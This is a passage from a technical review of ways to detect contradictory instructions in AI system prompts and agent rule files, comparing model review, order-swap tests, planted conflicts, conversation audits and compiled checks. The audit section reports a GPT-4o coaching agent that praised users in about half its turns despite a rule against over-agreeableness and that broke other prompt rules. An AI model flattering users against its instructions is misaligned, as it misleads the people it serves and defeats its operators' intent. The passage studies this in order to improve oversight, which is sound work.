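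In their own system, the model instead writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code for a conventional static analyzer to examine. The system discards a warning only if the analyzer rules out the error and the small program passes several checks. Across four models, it removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms without losing any bugs. But its accuracy with GPT-5.5 was 2 to 5.5 points lower than when the model decided which warnings to discard. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a filter that discarded all 200 warnings would be right 80% of the time and miss every bug.

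Li and colleagues explain that one execution is enough to confirm a bug, but discarding a warning requires ruling out every execution that could trigger it. Conflicts between instructions have a similar asymmetry. Dismissing a reported conflict requires showing that, in every situation the system can meet, some reply obeys all the rules. A model might test only the case of an English-speaking customer, write a refund reply that obeys both rules, and wrongly dismiss the refund conflict.

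A developer could ask the model for situations and sample replies, but judge each finding themselves and leave it open when the answer is unclear. A solver could decide the cases where the rules translate into logic. Most prompts have no equivalent of the static analyzer, so a person would have to do more of this work than in the kernel study.

### Swapping the order of two instructions

Some methods combine reading with testing. One borrows from metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs of several related runs are consistent with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance. Zhou and colleagues used a simple form of this check, in which they expected the same requirements to produce the same rules twice.

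To test whether two instructions in a prompt might conflict, a developer can reverse their order in a second copy and run the same conversations on both copies. The assistant should be able to obey compatible instructions in either order, so if it obeys only one, and which one depends on the order, the two probably conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* found that the first of two conflicting lines in a system message usually took precedence, which is why this test could work. But its researchers wrote those conflicts themselves, so they didn't measure how well reversing the order reveals unknown ones.

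One run of each version isn't enough. Suppose that whichever rule comes first wins 75% of the time. The two runs will then follow different rules with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

Running the original prompt twice would also produce different winners 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) by chance. With 20 runs of each version, the language rule would win about 15 times when it came first and about 5 times when it came second, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

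Swapping the order of two contradictory rules won't reveal the conflict if the model favours one rule regardless of position. Deleting a rule would be a useful additional test. If the assistant never includes the English notice for Spanish-speaking customers but starts to do so when the developer removes the language rule, that rule was blocking the notice. Swaps can also raise false alarms, because the sequence of instructions sometimes matters. "Look up the order" and "then offer a refund" describe a different procedure when reversed.

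Both versions still need a conversation in which the rules conflict. The method is therefore better for confirming a suspected conflict than for searching a whole prompt, which could contain thousands of pairs to swap.

### Planting contradictions to measure recall

A developer who runs a checker and gets five findings can't tell whether the prompt contains five conflicts or fifty. To estimate how much the checker misses, the developer can add known contradictions to a copy of the prompt and count how many it reports. If it reports 16 of 20, its measured recall is 80%, but with so small a sample, its true recall on conflicts like these could reasonably be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

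The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted conflicts are. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) warns that artificial bugs in software are relatively easy to spot, because they are usually small changes to a single instruction. The equivalent in a prompt would be to copy a rule and replace "always" with "never". A checker might find every such pair and still miss the refund conflict.

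The bug collection that Hassler and colleagues used suggests a better source of test conflicts. Its makers reinserted real bugs, and a developer could similarly use the prompt's edit history to restore conflicts that the team has already found and repaired. This still favours conflicts that people notice, so a test set should also include conditional conflicts and conflicts among three rules, with the rules some distance apart. The developer should report recall separately for each type, since a single average could hide the fact that a method missed every conditional conflict.

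Planting conflicts in a prompt is less useful for measuring precision. The original prompt may contain real conflicts that nobody knows about, so someone has to read each finding beyond the planted ones before counting it as a false alarm.

### Auditing recorded conversations

An audit compares what an assistant did in real conversations with what its prompt required. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027; released in September 2026 ahead of a conference) audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through thinking about their careers. Its data were all 17,930 turns from two studies, which used the same model with different prompts.

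They first defined nine things the agent might do in a turn, such as praising the user or challenging a plan. Two people independently labelled 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. Language models labelled everything only after their agreement with the human labels came within a set margin of the two people's agreement with each other. The two people agreed well on most categories but poorly on challenges, which were rare.

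The agent mostly followed rules that can be checked by counting. In the second study, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit. But it praised the user in 51.7% of its turns, although the prompt told it not to be overly agreeable, and it challenged the user in only 1.2%, although the prompt asked for gentle challenges. It challenged users almost as often (1.1%) in the first study, whose prompt didn't ask for challenges. The agent sometimes broke countable rules too. The first study's prompt told it to ask one question at a time, but it asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns.

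Nepal and colleagues looked for broken rules, not contradictions. A model can ignore an instruction for many reasons, so low compliance with one rule is weak evidence that it conflicts with another. An audit could better detect contradictions by checking compliance with two rules together. If the assistant usually obeys each rule but never obeys both in a particular situation, the developer should reread those two rules.

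How conversations are grouped affects whether a conflict shows up in the breach rate. Suppose the refund assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month and breaks the language rule by mistake in 1% of them. If 20 conversations reach the conflict and the model breaks the language rule in half of those, the total rises from about 100 breaches to about 110, an increase too small to notice. But among refunds to customers who don't write in English, the model breaks the language rule in 10 of 20 replies and the notice rule in the other 10.

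An audit covers situations that no tester thought of, because customers supply them. But it can find a conflict only after the situation has arisen, and it requires access to conversations that may be private.

### Turning instructions into checks on the agent's actions

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts the rules in a coding agent's context file into small programs that check what the agent does. The system splits the file at its headings and has a model rewrite each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about testing the backend. Another model then writes the check. Some checks intercept commands before they run, and others inspect the code or how its parts depend on each other. If a rule forbids running `npm run compile`, an agent that tries it gets an error message quoting the rule. When a program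 can't easily test a principle, a language model judges the change and issues a warning.

Sharma generated context files for 12 Python projects from their existing documentation and turned them into 788 checks. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code, and human reviewers judged 83% of a sample of 384 to be correct. On 300 programming tasks, 88.3% of an agent's final changes had no violations when it received feedback from the checks, compared with 67.0% when it had only the context file and 50.3% when a language model criticised its work.

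This comparison favours the checks, because the checks that gave the agent feedback were also used to measure its compliance. The share of tasks solved is a separate and more convincing measure. The agent solved 57.3% with the checks, 53.0% with the file alone and 52.3% with the model critic.

Compiled checks should expose some contradictory rules, although Sharma did not test any. Suppose the shop turned its language rule and notice rule into checks on outgoing replies. For a Spanish-speaking customer who is owed a refund, every reply the assistant tried would fail one check or the other. The assistant could no longer resolve the conflict silently, and the log would show the two checks failing alternately. In Sharma's experiment, 29 of the 300 runs used up all five rounds of feedback. A developer could search such runs for alternating failures, although a difficult task can also use up the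 rounds without any contradiction.

The developer could also run the checks on sample replies before deployment. If no sample passed every check, that would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the instructions conflict, since the samples might have been poor.

Strict checks can create conflicts that a sensible reader wouldn't see. Sharma's system reads ambiguous rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers everywhere in the project. If another section permits one of them for an old component, a check compiled from the first rule alone may block that exception. Sharma argues that such false alarms are useful because they force developers to write their exceptions down. That is reasonable when a developer is there to respond, but an agent working alone might get stuck.

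*SIGIL* (2026) compiles a whole written skill into a program that runs the agent, and validates an intermediate version first. That validation step would be a good point to check for contradictions, before the agent acts.

### Estimating how many conflicts remain

Two checkers can provide an estimate of what both have missed, without any planted conflicts. Suppose that one finds 20 real conflicts, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. The second checker found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all conflicts. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is about 30:

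estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

About 5 conflicts therefore remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 8 would have given a total of 37.5, with 10 or 11 still unfound, and an overlap of 12 would have given 25, with 2 unfound.

The calculation assumes that the checkers are independent, meaning that whether the first finds a conflict doesn't affect the second's chance of finding it. Two language models could easily violate this assumption by finding the same obvious contradictions and missing the same conditional ones. If the prompt contained another 10 conflicts that neither model could detect, the lists and the estimate would be unchanged, but 15 conflicts would remain instead of 5. Hassler and colleagues found that different fuzzers also discover very similar sets of bugs.

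The formula instead overestimates the total when each checker specialises in faults that the other misses. In the comparison, the fuzzers found 43 bugs and the static analyzers found 40, including 10 that both found. The formula gives 43 × 40 / 10 = 172, but the collection contained only 112. An estimate from two similar models is therefore best treated as a minimum, while an estimate from a prompt reader and a set of tests may be too high.

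False alarms also distort the estimate. If 4 of the first checker's 20 findings were wrong, the estimate should have been 16 × 15 / 10 = 24. Before calculating it, someone has to verify the findings and decide when two differently worded findings describe the same conflict. The checkers must also work separately. Arbiter's models can't provide an overlap because each had instructions not to repeat earlier models' findings.

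The overlap can also be used to test whether planted conflicts were too easy to find. In the example, the second checker found half of the conflicts that the first one found. If it had found 90% of the planted conflicts, those would probably be easier to find than the real ones.

### The methods side by side

The planted contradictions in this table measure another method's recall, while the other rows are ways to find or confirm conflicts.

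| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reading the prompt | Time and knowledge of the deployment | Contradictions in the wording, some conditional conflicts | Rules far apart in a long file, situations the reader doesn't imagine | Intended exceptions |
| Rule-based evaluator | Labels for each instruction and a list of conflict types | Conflicts of the listed types | Unlisted types, and groups of three if it compares pairs | Exceptions and harmless overlaps |
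| Logic solver | Rules in formal logic and facts about the deployment | Conditional conflicts, conflicts among three or more rules | Vague instructions, conflicts that depend on a missing fact | Mistakes in translation |
| Another model reading the prompt | Everything the running model receives, plus relevant code | Many kinds of fault, including unexpected ones | Blind spots that models share | Compatible rules, problems that unseen code prevents |
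| Ordinary tests | Sample conversations and a test oracle | Conflicts that a test reaches and the oracle checks | Rare situations, rules the oracle ignores | Random mistakes by the model |
| Order-swapped tests | Two suspect rules, a triggering conversation and repeated runs | Conflicts that the model settles by position | Conflicts where the same rule always wins | Instructions whose order carries meaning |
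| Planted contradictions | A copy of the prompt and realistic conflicts | The share of known conflicts that a checker reports | Weakness on conflicts unlike the planted ones | Real conflicts that nobody knew were there |
| Conversation audit | Recorded conversations and reliable labels | Rules that the assistant breaks in real use, including pairs it never obeys together | Situations that haven't arisen yet | Rules that the model ignores for other reasons |
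| Compiled checks | Rules that a program can test | Forbidden actions, and rules that together block every action | Most rules about manner, conflicts that no run has reached | Strict readings of ambiguous rules |
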